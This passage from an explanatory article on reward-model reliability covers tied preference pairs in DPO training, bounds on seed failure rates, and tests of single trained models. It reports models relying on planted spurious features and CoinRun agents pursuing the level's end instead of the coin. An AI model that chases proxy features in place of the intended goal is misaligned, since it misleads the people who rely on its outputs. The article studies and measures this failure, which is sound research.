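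Both papers use direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network. The reward is implicit: an answer's reward is higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the original model. The margin $m$ is the difference in this reward between two answers. For a tie, either answer is equally likely to get the "better" label, so the average loss is

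$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin $m$ is 0 and the model scores the answers equally. It rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.02 at a margin of 4. The gradient that moves the margin towards zero is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, which is 0 at a margin of 0 and 0.76 at a margin of 2. A tie that the model already scores equally therefore contributes no gradient.

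Moya and colleagues train the model without ties, then select the ties with the largest margins in either direction, which requires only running the model on each pair. They prove that, to a first approximation, no other rule based on margins alone has a better expected effect in a simplified linear model with normally distributed differences between tied answers.

They tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, using two tasks with planted spurious features. In the hotel recommendation task, irrelevant details such as the building's age predicted the better hotel. In the emoji task, the safe answer to a question usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed both patterns. With 500 ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1 percent when the ties were selected and 74.6 percent when they were chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 percent.

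The main results are averages over seeds with 95 percent confidence intervals, not results for individual seeds. Such an interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and it can be narrow even if a steady share of seeds fails. The averages do set a limit, though. Suppose a run fails when its accuracy is below 50 percent. If a share $f$ of the runs fails and no run can exceed 100 percent, the average accuracy $M$ must satisfy

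$$M \le 0.5f + (1-f), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \le 2(1-M)$$

At most 16 percent of the hotel runs could have failed with selected ties, and at most 51 percent with random ties. On the emoji task, the limits are 63 percent with selected ties and 81 percent with random ties.

Ties may correct errors that changing the seed would not. Moya and colleagues explain that reliance on a spurious feature can persist even with unlimited data, because the correlation is present in the source of the data. In their linear model, the loss has a single minimum, so every seed given the same data would learn the same reliance regardless of its starting weights. But to create useful ties, the designer has to know the spurious feature well enough to change it without changing the quality of the answer, which is much easier with emojis than with a confident tone.

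### When a model is trained only once

A company that pretrains a large model only once cannot measure how often pretraining fails across seeds. Even if the model passes every test, a single run leaves the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the whole procedure's failure rate at 95 percent.

The company can repeat only the cheaper stages by keeping the pretrained model fixed, fine-tuning 20 reward models on it with different seeds, and counting how many fail. If none do, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14 percent for reward models built on this pretrained model. That may be all the company needs if it plans to keep using the same pretrained model. The count is weak evidence of what another pretraining run would have produced, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the variation between pretraining runs is substantial. All 20 reward models could pass, or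 all could fail, because of the pretrained model they share.

Another option is to repeat the procedure with smaller models. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, so other researchers can study the effect of pretraining seeds without doing the pretraining themselves. Measuring the failure rate at several sizes would show whether it changes with scale, but extending the trend to a much larger model would still be a guess. Simplifying a task to save compute can also make agents fail for different reasons. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced textured backgrounds with grey ones, the difference between red and green lines disappeared, but many more agents lost their competence. They also caution that their simplified maze may be too uniform for agents to learn to generalise meaningfully.

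The third substitute is to test the one model directly. Swapped pairs work on a single reward model, and so do ties. Moya and colleagues measure reliance on a spurious feature by the average squared margin over a set of $N$ ties that they keep out of training:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2$$

A model that ignores the feature scores 0. If every margin is 2 in size, $E$ is 4, and the model gives one of two equally good answers an 88 percent probability of being better. Like swapped pairs, these ties cover only the features that the designer thought to vary. Comparing a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning can reveal other features, such as the sudden increase in lists, if someone reads enough answers to notice.

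The result of a test also depends on which part of the system it examines. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running past it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Someone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

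A direct test of a particular model can be more useful to its users than a failure rate, but it does not show how likely the same training procedure is to produce another model that passes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a finding about one trained model might not hold after retraining with a different seed, so a company that retrains its reward model should repeat the tests even if the data and code have not changed.
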